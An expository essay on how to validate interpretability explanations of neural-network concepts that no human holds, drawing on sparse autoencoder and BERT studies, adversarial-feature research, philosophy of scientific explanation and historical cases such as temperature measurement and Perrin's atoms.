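# How to validate explanations of concepts that no human holds

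## What there is to validate when nobody has the concept

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how such a network gets from its input to its output. Researchers usually identify something inside the network and name it after what it responds to or tracks, such as dogs or whether a sentence is a question. People then check the name against examples, which requires somebody who already has the concept. But a network that has learned from more text than anyone could read, or from millions of games against itself, may rely on something for which nobody has a word or even an intuition, and then nobody can do this check.

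Such an explanation may still be open to checking, but it takes some care to say what there is to check.

### Activations, directions and dictionaries

While a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. Real activations are long (768 numbers in BERT, Google's 2018 language model), so this example uses a layer with only three. One sentence produces the activation (3, 1, 4), and another produces (4, 1, −3).

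A concept vector is a direction in this space of activations that researchers take to represent one concept. We can measure how far an activation points in that direction by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, which gives the dot product. For the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), the first sentence scores 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the second scores 2.4 + 0 − 2.4 = 0. If the direction represents "question", the first sentence registers strongly as a question and the second doesn't register as one.

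Researchers get their directions in several ways. The crudest is to take one neuron, or one position in the list, which gives a direction such as (1, 0, 0). Another is to train a probe, a small classifier that works on the activations. Researchers usually collect examples that show the concept and random examples that do not, train a linear classifier to separate their activations, and take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, as described in Bau Lab's *Week 10* course notes. Somebody has to sort the examples first, so this kind of probe finds only concepts that somebody already has.

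A sparse autoencoder needs no sorting. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. With (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 1, 0) among the dictionary's entries, the activation (3, 1, 4) becomes 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 1 × (0, 1, 0), and every other entry stays at zero. In the notation of Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an encoder turns the activation x into a list of dictionary weights f, and a decoder turns the weights back into an approximation of x:

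$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Training reduces the squared error between x and its reconstruction while keeping most of the weights in f at zero. Sun and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768 entries on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The result is thousands of numbered but unnamed directions.

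### The recognition test

To name a direction, researchers usually run a large set of texts or images through the network, sort them by their score along the direction, and ask what the top ten or so have in common. In this recognition test, researchers label the direction with a concept if a person recognizes it in those examples. Language models can now examine the examples and score the labels, which makes the test faster but doesn't change its logic.

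In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that labelling a neuron from the sentences that most activate it can go badly wrong. They fed BERT 624,712 sentences from four collections and looked at which ones most activated individual neurons in the last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described events and began with a date ("On 15 September 1940 ..."). Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of the collections would have confidently given the neuron a clear label.

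To check how general the effect was, the researchers then examined top-ten lists for 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions, along with 29 sets of ten randomly drawn sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing whether it was a top-ten list or a random draw. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. Directions that nobody had any reason to think BERT used therefore looked as meaningful as neurons. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

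Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. First, each collection of sentences occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the extreme sentences along any direction come from different regions depending on the collection. Second, sentences on similar subjects lie close together within a region, so the extreme sentences along any direction tend to be neighbours and therefore alike. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another reported 40 in 25.

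The experiment shows that a convincing top-ten list is weak evidence, because random directions produce convincing lists too. It covers only one model, now an old one, and only the last layer thoroughly. BERT's directions may still have meaning, since some words did become steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction. This held in all four collections for 1.9% of the combinations of neuron and word, and within any single collection for between 23% and 30%.

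The opposite mistake is to discard something real because it looks like noise. Some entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are active on 10% to 50% of all words. Their examples have no visible theme, and researchers suspected that they were by-products of training the autoencoder. Sun and colleagues found that they come from the network itself. They deleted the subspace spanned by these dense entries from Gemma's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, which learned almost no dense entries. When they instead deleted the subspace of an equal number of ordinary entries, dense entries appeared again.

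Some of these entries also had a function. One group can't be interpreted from the texts that activate it, and the words it promotes are mostly rare junk. Yet removing certain directions in this group changed the entropy of the model's predictions (how undecided it was about the next word) far more than removing random ones did. Much of that effect disappeared when the researchers froze the step that rescales the activation. People have a concept of uncertainty, but the recognition test still misses this variable because the text doesn't show how undecided a model is about the next word.

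The classic example of a pattern people cannot see comes from image classifiers. Adversarial examples are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the classifiers were responding to real patterns, though most researchers had taken these errors for glitches. The paper defines a feature f as any function from images to numbers. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, f is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y · f(x) is above some positive ρ. It is robust if a correlation remains after an adversary has made the worst permitted small change to each image. The paper attributes adversarial examples to features that are useful but not robust.

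To show that such features exist and matter, they took each training image, picked another class at random, altered the image imperceptibly until a standard classifier put it in that class, and stored it under the new label. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example. The whole training set looks mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it still classified unaltered test images with good accuracy. Only the alterations connected the images to their new labels in a useful way, so the alterations that produced the label "cat" must have contained something also present in ordinary images of cats.

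Researchers still disagree about what these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) contests the account and describes the non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to humans. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with patterns people do see and may be more interpretable than they look. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that networks can learn from non-robust features but finds that some adversarial images don't use them and instead exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for.

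The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks which inscrutable features are real but open only to "alien" perception, and which are artefacts of deep learning, comparable to lens flares in photography. A lens flare can help you predict roughly where the sun was, but it is not an object in the scene. So predictive success alone does not settle whether a network has found something in the world, and neither does human recognition. Buckner recalls Quine's explanation that people find some properties natural because evolution tuned our senses to properties that helped our ancestors survive. That is a decent reason to trust familiar properties, but no reason to think that unfamiliar ones are unreal.

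### What machines have and people lack

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calls the space of what machines represent M and the space of what humans represent H. The two overlap in M ∩ H, but some things are only in H, and others, written M − H, are only in M. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a study of the chess program AlphaZero, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), including Kim, complain that interpretability has mostly tried to "shoehorn" M into the overlap. The standard illustration of M − H is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which astonished the commentators. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) say that nobody yet understands the general concept behind the move, if there was one.

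Hewitt and colleagues concede that this picture is a little too clean. They expect that even the concepts people and machines seem to share would prove different on careful inspection. Their example is a neuron that OpenAI researchers found in 2017 and called the "sentiment neuron" because it correlated with whether a text was positive or negative. They would rather give it a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in systematic ways. If they are right, a mild form of the missing-concept problem already exists in systems that are not superhuman, whenever a familiar word only approximately describes a machine's concept.

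M − H also includes things that need different treatment. Schut and colleagues distinguish new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge from knowledge that people do not yet have. For validation, it helps to divide the second group further by whether a person could ever acquire the knowledge.

The mildest case is a new combination of known concepts, such as a chess plan that joins familiar ideas in a way no textbook recommends. People can describe it in existing words, although Hewitt and colleagues warn that the description may be "long and cumbersome". They can also check the description piece by piece because they understand every piece.

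Other concepts have no workable description in existing vocabulary, but a person could learn them from examples and practice. Schut and colleagues and Hewitt and colleagues both use the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that a learner can grasp some things only with help from a more capable partner, and that a concept can be taught only if the learner can grasp it with such help. Someone who has learned the concept can then act as a judge of it, though what they learned may differ from what the network has.

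Finally, there may be concepts that no person could ever grasp, because they involve too many variables at once or depend on differences our senses do not register. No human could judge explanations of these concepts directly, so all the checking would have to rely on measurements. The imperceptible image features are the best candidates so far, though Buckner mentions that augmented-reality headsets might let people see even these. No one has shown that any particular concept is ungraspable. A failed attempt to learn a concept does not show this, because the concept may only be hard and badly taught.

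*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) describes a conjecture by Olah, one of the founders of modern interpretability research, about how models' concepts change as the models get stronger. Very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. Concepts then get clearer as models improve, up to about human level. Beyond that, Olah expects them to become "still crisp but now quite alien". In the comments, he called the summary pretty accurate and added that he expected very useful abstractions that "take more and more effort to understand", which suggests concepts that are hard for humans to learn more than ones they could never grasp.

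The evidence for the curve is thin. Support for its rising part comes from image classifiers, where the stronger InceptionV1 is more interpretable than the older AlexNet. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, quoted in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, doubts that language models follow the curve, since single-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. Daniel Filan, reviewing the original post a year or so later, objected that concepts can look close to human ones without anyone knowing how the network builds them, and he pointed to the bizarre images that maximise a neuron's activation when the search has few enough constraints. His objection applies to the recognition test as well as the curve, because the claim that concepts get clearer on the way to human level depends on people finding them recognisable.

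The opposite view is the natural abstractions hypothesis, a research programme of John Wentworth's, which holds that the world's structure leads almost any capable learner to the same basic concepts. There is some evidence that separately trained networks converge, although two networks could converge on a concept that no human has. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024), a student essay from XLab at the University of Chicago, proposes a compromise. It argues that concepts for things people perceive, such as dogs and chairs, are likely to stay shared, because there may ultimately be no better way to identify dogs than by the features people use. Theoretical concepts are likely to become alien, just as physics has changed greatly since the ancient Greeks while the concept of a dog has stayed much the same.

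The compromise is plausible for theory but less secure for dogs. The classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues studied had learned human categories from human labels, but still relied partly on features that no person can see. A network may label the same things as dogs that people do but use a different process, and an explanation of the network has to describe that process.

### Three claims, and where familiarity creeps back

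When a researcher says "this direction represents X", the sentence contains three claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

The existence claim is that the network has a stable internal variable, not an artefact of the method. Being able to compute a score for every input does not establish this, because any direction, even a random one, yields such a score. It is better evidence if researchers find the variable again after they retrain or replace the tool that found it, as in the deletion experiment on Gemma.

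The use claim is that the network's behaviour depends on the variable. A successful probe doesn't establish this, because a probe will detect information in an activation whether or not any later layer uses it.

The content claim is that a description correctly says what the variable stands for. It is the hardest claim to settle because there is nearly always a rival description that passes the same test on the same data. For example, "song titles" and "questions with a quotation inside them" both fit neuron 221 on the Quora sentences. Only sentences that fit one description but not the other could distinguish between the two.

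We may be able to establish that an alien concept exists and that the network uses it long before anybody has a claim about its content worth testing. The recognition test starts instead from a content claim and gives it modest support at best, but people are then tempted to treat existence and use as settled. Recognition measures whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it makes sense to people. Bau Lab makes a related distinction between plausible explanations and faithful ones, which match what the network does.

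A test without a human judge can look neutral and still favour concepts that resemble those people already have. The bias may come from the choice of texts on which to examine a direction, or from a filter that drops directions for which nobody found a label. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods that force explanations to look tidy to humans can hide features the network relies on. Their own definition also depends on human judgement, because people set the standard for which changes to an image are "small" enough to permit.

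The judge can also be a language model trained on human writing. Among the dense entries in Gemma, Sun and colleagues found pairs of opposed directions whose apparent meaning shifts with the text. One pair seems to separate facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They pushed the model along these directions while it wrote, and had a language model judge which side of the pair each continuation resembled. For this pair, the judge answered "unclear" 4% of the time when it compared the continuations with examples from the same passage, and 71% of the time when the examples came from other passages. The directions may work as registers that hold whatever the current topic is. But Sun and colleagues cannot rule out that each direction has a single uninterpretable meaning across all the passages. A judge trained on human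 writing would probably answer "unclear" in that case too.

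## Does an explanation need someone who can grasp it?

Suppose someone produced a description of one of Gemma's dense directions that was correct in every detail but too intricate for any person to follow. Some philosophers would still call it an explanation. Others would call it a true record that explains nothing until somebody can use it. If someone must be able to understand a description for it to count as an explanation, researchers validating it may fairly reject one that nobody can follow. Otherwise, people's success in understanding and using a description is only one possible sign that it is right.

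### Explanations as facts about the world

In *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher Craver (2014) points out that people use the word "explain" in several ways. His example is the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. We can say that a teacher, Jon, explains it to a class. We can also say that the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the cell's changing voltage, explains it, or (a little awkwardly) that the picture in Jon's head does. Finally, we can say that the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane explains the pulse. Craver calls this last use ontic, meaning that it concerns what exists, and it involves no teacher, text or mind. Wesley Salmon, whom Craver quotes, held that explanations in this sense "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them".

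Craver's main argument starts from the standards by which we judge explanations:

1. Some lectures, models and mental pictures explain a phenomenon, and others only seem to.
2. The audience's satisfaction does not mark the difference. If Jon teaches that black holes inside the cell cause the pulse, his students may follow him perfectly and repeat it in the exam.
3. The difference is whether the lecture or model correctly identifies what produces the pulse.
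4. Ions produce the pulse whether or not anyone knows it.
5. So the explanation that lectures and models have to live up to does not depend on anybody's grasp of it.

One can accept the first four steps and still say that the ions are what an explanation is about, not an explanation themselves. Craver replies that it is natural to say that some phenomena have explanations but are too complex for us ever to understand. Fensholt disputes this appeal to usage in *Against the Linguistic Strategy for the Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, and Craver notes that the German *erklären* lacks the ambiguity of the English "explain" because it implies making something clear. *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016) rejects the ontic view outright, arguing that explaining is something people do with representations, and that what they explain in the first instance is a particular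 research programme's representation of the phenomenon.

Much of this disagreement is about how to use the word "explanation". Someone who reserves the word for representations can still agree that a representation must get the causes right. Illari (2013) argues that good mechanistic explanations must meet both ontic and epistemic standards, and that Craver and his opponent William Bechtel agree on this.

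The ontic standards require more than truth. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations describe very accurately how easily ions pass through the membrane at each voltage, but nobody knew the mechanism until researchers discovered the channels that open and close in the membrane. Similarly, if a third neuron drives both neuron A and neuron B, and neither affects the other, we can predict A's firing from B's, but B's firing doesn't explain A's.

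Carl Hempel also took the audience out of explanation, but by another route. For him an explanation is an argument: it states laws and particular facts from which the event follows, either certainly or with high probability. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, grants that in everyday speech an account explains something to one person and not to another. But "proof" works the same way in everyday speech. What convinces a beginner may not be a proof to a mathematician, and mathematics still has a concept of proof that mentions nobody. Hempel wanted a concept of explanation like that. (Proofs too long for any person to survey put some strain on the comparison.)

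Hempel also argued against the idea that explaining means reducing the unfamiliar to the familiar, which is about the best justification the recognition test could have. Scientists often explain familiar things with unfamiliar ideas. Everybody is familiar with the dark night sky, but in a static universe evenly filled with stars it should be bright. The explanation Hempel cited is that the universe is expanding, which is far stranger than a dark sky. Familiar ideas can also fail to explain anything. One account of telepathy held that a common subconscious connects minds, much as islands are connected under the sea. This is easy to grasp, but it doesn't predict when telepathy should occur, so no observation could count against it. Hempel concluded that familiarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for explanation.

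Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, agrees about familiarity (most of us are familiar with refrigerators but cannot say how they work) but thinks Hempel dismissed understanding too quickly. Hempel called understanding "pragmatic", which Friedman says can mean either psychological or subjective. Understanding is psychological because it involves people's thoughts, but it doesn't follow that it varies from person to person. Rational belief is psychological too, yet evidence that makes a belief rational does so for anyone. Friedman therefore sees no reason why there can't be an objective sense of scientific understanding, constant across a fairly large class of people.

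If Friedman is right, whether people grasp an explanation could be a reasonable test of it, provided that researchers measure what people can do with a description and not how satisfied they feel. On the ontic view, though, this test can err in both directions. People can accept a false explanation, as Jon's students did with the black holes. They can also fail to understand an accurate one, as in Craver's example of a lecture that confuses the class only because they lack the background knowledge it presupposes. Likewise, when an AI researcher doesn't understand a description of an unfamiliar concept, the description may be wrong or the researcher may lack the background to follow it.

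### Explanations as something to use

Henk de Regt argues in detail for giving the audience a larger role. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarizes the central argument in its review of his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. The argument is that the aims of science require intelligible theories, because one of those aims is to provide correct explanations and scientists can do so only by using such theories.

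In *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, de Regt calls a theory intelligible if scientists have the skills to use it fruitfully. The theory need not be familiar, though familiarity may help, as may simplicity or the possibility of drawing a picture. His test for the physical sciences is whether scientists can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. Someone who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see at once that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. For de Regt, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and doesn't contradict itself.

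Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers can read every weight of a neural network exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still do not understand the system. The complete list of weights is accurate, but nobody can tell from it roughly what the network will do without running it. Craver could reject the list as an explanation for a different reason. He thinks an explanatory text should include all and only the relevant factors, and much of the list may be irrelevant to the behaviour in question.

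However, de Regt's conditions are too easy to satisfy. The review objects that just-so stories seem to meet them, because a story made up to fit the facts can be usable, consistent and in agreement with the evidence. For example, a researcher with only the Quora questions could have used the song label for Neuron 221 comfortably and found nothing against it. In a well-known problem case for theories of explanation, one can work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, but most people deny that the shadow explains the height. The review reports that de Regt thinks it does in some contexts. Anyone who wants to know how a network produces its output can't accept explanations of this kind, because an output often reveals a good deal about the activation that caused it, and using the output to explain the activation would get the mechanism backwards.

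De Regt and Dieks (2002) argue in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that which theories count as intelligible depends on context and can change over time. So even if an explanation does need someone who can grasp it, researchers who can't grasp one today can only report that they don't yet have the skills to do so.

Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa distinguish explanation from understanding more sharply. Strevens holds that understanding a phenomenon scientifically means grasping a correct explanation of it, and Khalifa treats understanding as a kind of knowledge of explanations. Both make the person's state a condition of understanding, so an explanation could be correct even if nobody grasps it. Validation needs this distinction because a test that gives a single mark for whether a description is correct and whether anyone can follow it will penalise true descriptions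 of difficult concepts.

### Who counts as someone

Philosophers who think someone must grasp an explanation still have to specify who. De Regt's test refers to scientists in a given context, with the training of their community, rather than to laypeople. One scientist doesn't have to grasp the whole explanation. Hundreds of engineers together know how an airliner works, though probably none of them knows all of it. But someone must be able to grasp each part, and someone must be able to check how the parts fit together. A concept that depends on a thousand variables at once may not divide into such parts.

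In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that computers extend our mathematical powers much as telescopes extend our eyes, so science is no longer limited to what unaided people can do. In a 2009 paper on computer simulation, he called a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know everything about the process that matters for knowledge. The process is essentially opaque if the agent's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Both definitions are relative to an agent, so a network is always opaque *to* somebody, and opacity that isn't essential can end when that agent learns more or gets better tools.

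Humphreys separates today's hybrid science, in which people still do part of the work, from a possible automated science in which they do none. In automated science, the "someone" who grasps an explanation could be a machine. De Regt's wording allows this, since a machine could have the skill to see what follows from a theory without calculating every detail. But a network already uses its own concepts fruitfully, so if it could count as its own audience, every concept in it would automatically be intelligible. The machine that grasps the explanation must therefore at least be different from the one being explained, and must work from the explanation alone, without the original weights.

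### Could a concept be beyond translation altogether?

Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) contains the best-known argument that a wholly alien set of concepts makes no sense. In outline:

1. Having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language, so two schemes differ only if one language does not translate into the other.
2. To call an untranslatable language a conceptual scheme is to say that its sentences fit the world, which amounts to saying that they are largely true.
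3. We understand truth for a language through statements like "*Schnee ist weiss* is true if and only if snow is white", which translate its sentences into our own.
4. So we have no grip on the idea of a language that is largely true and yet untranslatable.

Davidson also argues that any evidence that we could never interpret a creature's noises would equally be evidence that they were not speech. For cases where translation partly fails, he argues that we can identify a disagreement only against a large background of agreement, and that even then we can't clearly say whether the other party has different concepts or just different beliefs.

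A similar difficulty arises in the definition of representation that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt from the philosopher Harding, although Davidson was writing about speakers and a direction in activation space belongs to no language. An activation represents a property Z if it carries information about Z, if removing that information makes the network worse at its task, and if the activation can misrepresent an input as having Z. To meet the last condition, researchers must be able to transplant information about Z from one input's activation into another's and make the network more likely to treat the second input, wrongly, as having Z. All three conditions refer to Z, so a researcher who cannot specify Z can neither state nor test the hypothesis that an activation represents it.

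Specifying Z requires less than understanding it, though. A long list of cases might be enough, or a procedure that generates them. Ilyas and colleagues had no description of the imperceptible patterns in their images, but they could produce the patterns and say that these helped a network recognise cats. That is already a partial translation. If a variable had no connection with anything we can describe, Davidson could fairly ask what evidence there was that it was a concept at all.

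Thomas Nagel thinks this line of argument confuses what exists with what we can conceive. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagines people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They could not grasp general relativity, though it would still be true of their world. If one of them suspected that there were facts beyond their reach, he would be right, even if a companion called the suspicion meaningless. We may be in the same position. A Davidsonian can answer that the story works only because *we* understand relativity and can say what these people are missing. Nagel's example still shows that a community's failure to translate something is poor evidence that there is nothing to translate, although it does not describe a fact that nobody could ever express.

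In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property, as a rat's mind is closed to things a monkey can grasp. He argues that a real, natural property of the brain accounts for consciousness, but that we are closed to it because neither introspection nor perception of the brain could lead us to it. Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey can't even understand questions about electrons, whereas we do understand the question McGinn says we can't answer. Researchers can likewise ask what a direction in a network tracks, which weakens the comparison with animals but doesn't guarantee an answer. McGinn's argument also relies on consciousness being especially hard to observe, whereas a network's activations are easy to observe.

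Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply externalism to AI. Externalism is the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on its causes and history, not only on what is in the speaker's head. For example, people spoke about H₂O for thousands of years before anyone had the concept of a molecule. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they propose removing the features specific to humans from externalist theories and applying the rest to machines. In a later chapter, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, they find it highly plausible that sophisticated AI systems, because they acquire content so differently from humans, have alien content, meaning content that humans do not or cannot express. If they are right, there can be a fact about what an internal variable stands for before anybody can state it, and a description that everyone finds natural can still be wrong.

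Externalism doesn't tell us how to find out, and consulting another machine may not settle the question. Davidson considered a case where we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians claim to translate Plutonian, which we cannot. How would we tell that the Saturnians were translating? We are in the same position when an AI system reports that it has understood another system's alien concept, unless the report has consequences we can check.

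### Faithful to the network, chosen for a reader

Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to give interpretability research an ontic target. They propose that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which is the steps by which it computes an output from its learned representations. They call an idealised statement of these steps the ur-explanation. A researcher's explanation is explanatorily faithful, on a given set of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer are close to the network's actual activations. This is a stricter standard than behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the network give the same outputs. For example, two programs can return the same sorted list by different methods, and perhaps only one of them describes the network's method.

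This definition doesn't refer to humans understanding the explanation, and nor does Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument that researchers can tell when they have met it. They adapt the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. They first argue that networks predict new data so well that it would be miraculous if their representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They then argue that if a researcher's explanation predicts the relevant information in the activations at every layer, and the activations pass Harding's conditions under intervention, it would be miraculous if the explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

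The second use is more convincing. A network can predict well by relying on something like Buckner's lens flares, and there is nothing miraculous about that, so predictive success is not enough to show that the network has found real things in the world, as the first use requires. The second use concerns only the network, where researchers can measure and alter the values in question. Even there, two rival descriptions might predict the same activations equally well on every input anyone has tried.

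The definition would also accept an exact copy of the network, which would match every activation perfectly and explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this by requiring explanations to compress information in a way that helps somebody understand it, since a zip file compresses data without making it any clearer. Whether something is a good explanation therefore depends again on who is interpreting it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation varies with the interpreter's existing concepts and goals. For example, crude steering of a model needs less precision than a guarantee about its behaviour.

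Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that a network's concepts lie along directions and that only a few are active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say researchers choose such assumptions because they have reason to think them good guesses about the data, or because they expect the results to be easier for humans to understand. Only the first reason bears on whether an explanation is correct. Choosing assumptions for the second reason implicitly selects for familiar explanations before anyone has looked at an example.

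Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that people could not understand even with effort, translation and good explanations. They conjecture that such concepts play little part in what networks do. The strong version of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a broad class of intelligent systems, and the weak version is that humans can understand most of it. They offer no argument for either version, and they think interpretability would face insurmountable obstacles if the weak one were false. By their own ontic definition, though, the explanations would still exist even if people could not grasp them.

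Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch. Any universal computer can simulate any other, so perhaps any mind above a certain level can understand any other, given enough time, external memory and tools. But a patient person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out every multiplication in a language model and finish with no idea of what it was doing. The simulation need not give them the ability De Regt tests for, which is to see the consequences *without* the exact calculation. The weak principle is more plausible, but much depends on how one measures "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the share of variance explained, but a concept that is rarely active could account for almost none of the variance and still decide the rare cases that people most wanted explained.

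## How science came to accept concepts nobody had held

Scientists have several times had to decide whether to accept a concept before anyone had an intuition for it. We know how some of those decisions turned out, so we can ask which checks separated the concepts that lasted from the ones that didn't.

### Temperature before there was a true thermometer

People can feel hot and cold, but they can't tell by touch whether the step from 20 to 30 degrees is the same size as the step from 70 to 80. Early thermometers couldn't settle this either, because those filled with different liquids gave different readings. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name, compares three thermometers that all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one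 reads 26.

Chang calls the difficulty the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means lawlike):

1. We want to measure temperature, but we can't observe it directly.
2. So we observe something else, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. To turn heights into temperatures, we need the law that connects them.
4. To find that law by experiment, we would already have to know the temperatures.

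A researcher studying an unfamiliar direction in a network has a similar problem. The direction gives every input a score, but the researcher has no independent measurement of the concept to compare the scores with.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid the problem by testing thermometers in mixtures of hot and cold water. On his scale water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, so equal parts of ice-cold and boiling water should have come to 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, and De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton argued from one theory of heat that the true temperature of such mixtures was higher than De Luc's figure, René-Just Haüy argued from another that it was lower, and nobody could settle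 the disagreement without a true thermometer.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers disagreed depending on their glass. When his air thermometer read 350°C, mercury read 360.5°C in one kind of glass and 354°C in another. Air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. The test assumes only that a body has one temperature at a time, so it needs no theory of heat.

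Regnault's test could not provide final proof, however, because one could always imagine something else to vary, as Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out. When Regnault used a different gas instead of air, the readings differed by almost 3 degrees. Several types of thermometer might each have been self-consistent but disagreed with the others. William Thomson later defined temperature through thermodynamics, and *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* reports that he and James Joule found that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with the new scale.

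The two achievements support different claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, philosophers who study measurement through its models ask for consistency across instruments, to show that a result belongs to the object and is not an artefact. They also ask for coherence with background theory, to show that the result measures the intended quantity. In this report's terms, Regnault's work mostly supports an existence claim, and Thomson and Joule's supports a content claim.

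### Atoms and spin

Around 1900 some serious scientists still regarded atoms as a convenient fiction. Jean Perrin's case against them relied on Avogadro's number, N, which is the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance (one gram-molecule). He suspended tiny grains of resin in water and counted them at different heights. If the grains behave like very large molecules, they should thin out with height as the atmosphere does:

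$$n(h) = n(0)\,e^{-Nmgh/RT}$$

Here n(h) is the concentration of grains at height h, m is a grain's mass minus the mass of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. Perrin could measure or look up everything except N, so he could calculate N from the counts.

He also measured how far the grains wandered as the water jostled them. Albert Einstein had shown in 1905 that the average squared displacement along one axis after time t should be

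$$\langle x^2\rangle = \frac{RT}{3\pi\eta a N}\,t$$

where η is the water's viscosity and a is the grain's radius. This gives N again, but from movement instead of height. *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* counts thirteen determinations in Perrin's work, including three of his own. Others used the blue of the sky and the helium that radium gives off. The values fell roughly between 6 and 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. If there were no molecules, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for the colour of the sky and the height of resin grains to give nearly the same number.

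Each determination rests on its own assumptions, such as the formula for a small sphere's drag in water. *Jean Perrin and the philosophers' stories* (2020) argues that Perrin used the agreement to support these assumptions as well as the values. That is reasonable as long as the methods don't share an error. Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, objects that philosophers who tell the story as a proof that atoms are real distort both the work and its significance. The agreement shows that matter comes in a definite number of units, but it gives very little information about what a unit is like inside.

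Agreement between methods can also be evidence for them when none is secure on its own. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. NYU's slides on a later chapter quote Chang's judgement that the methods of Wedgwood's critics were each as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that "Their main strength was in their agreement with each other."

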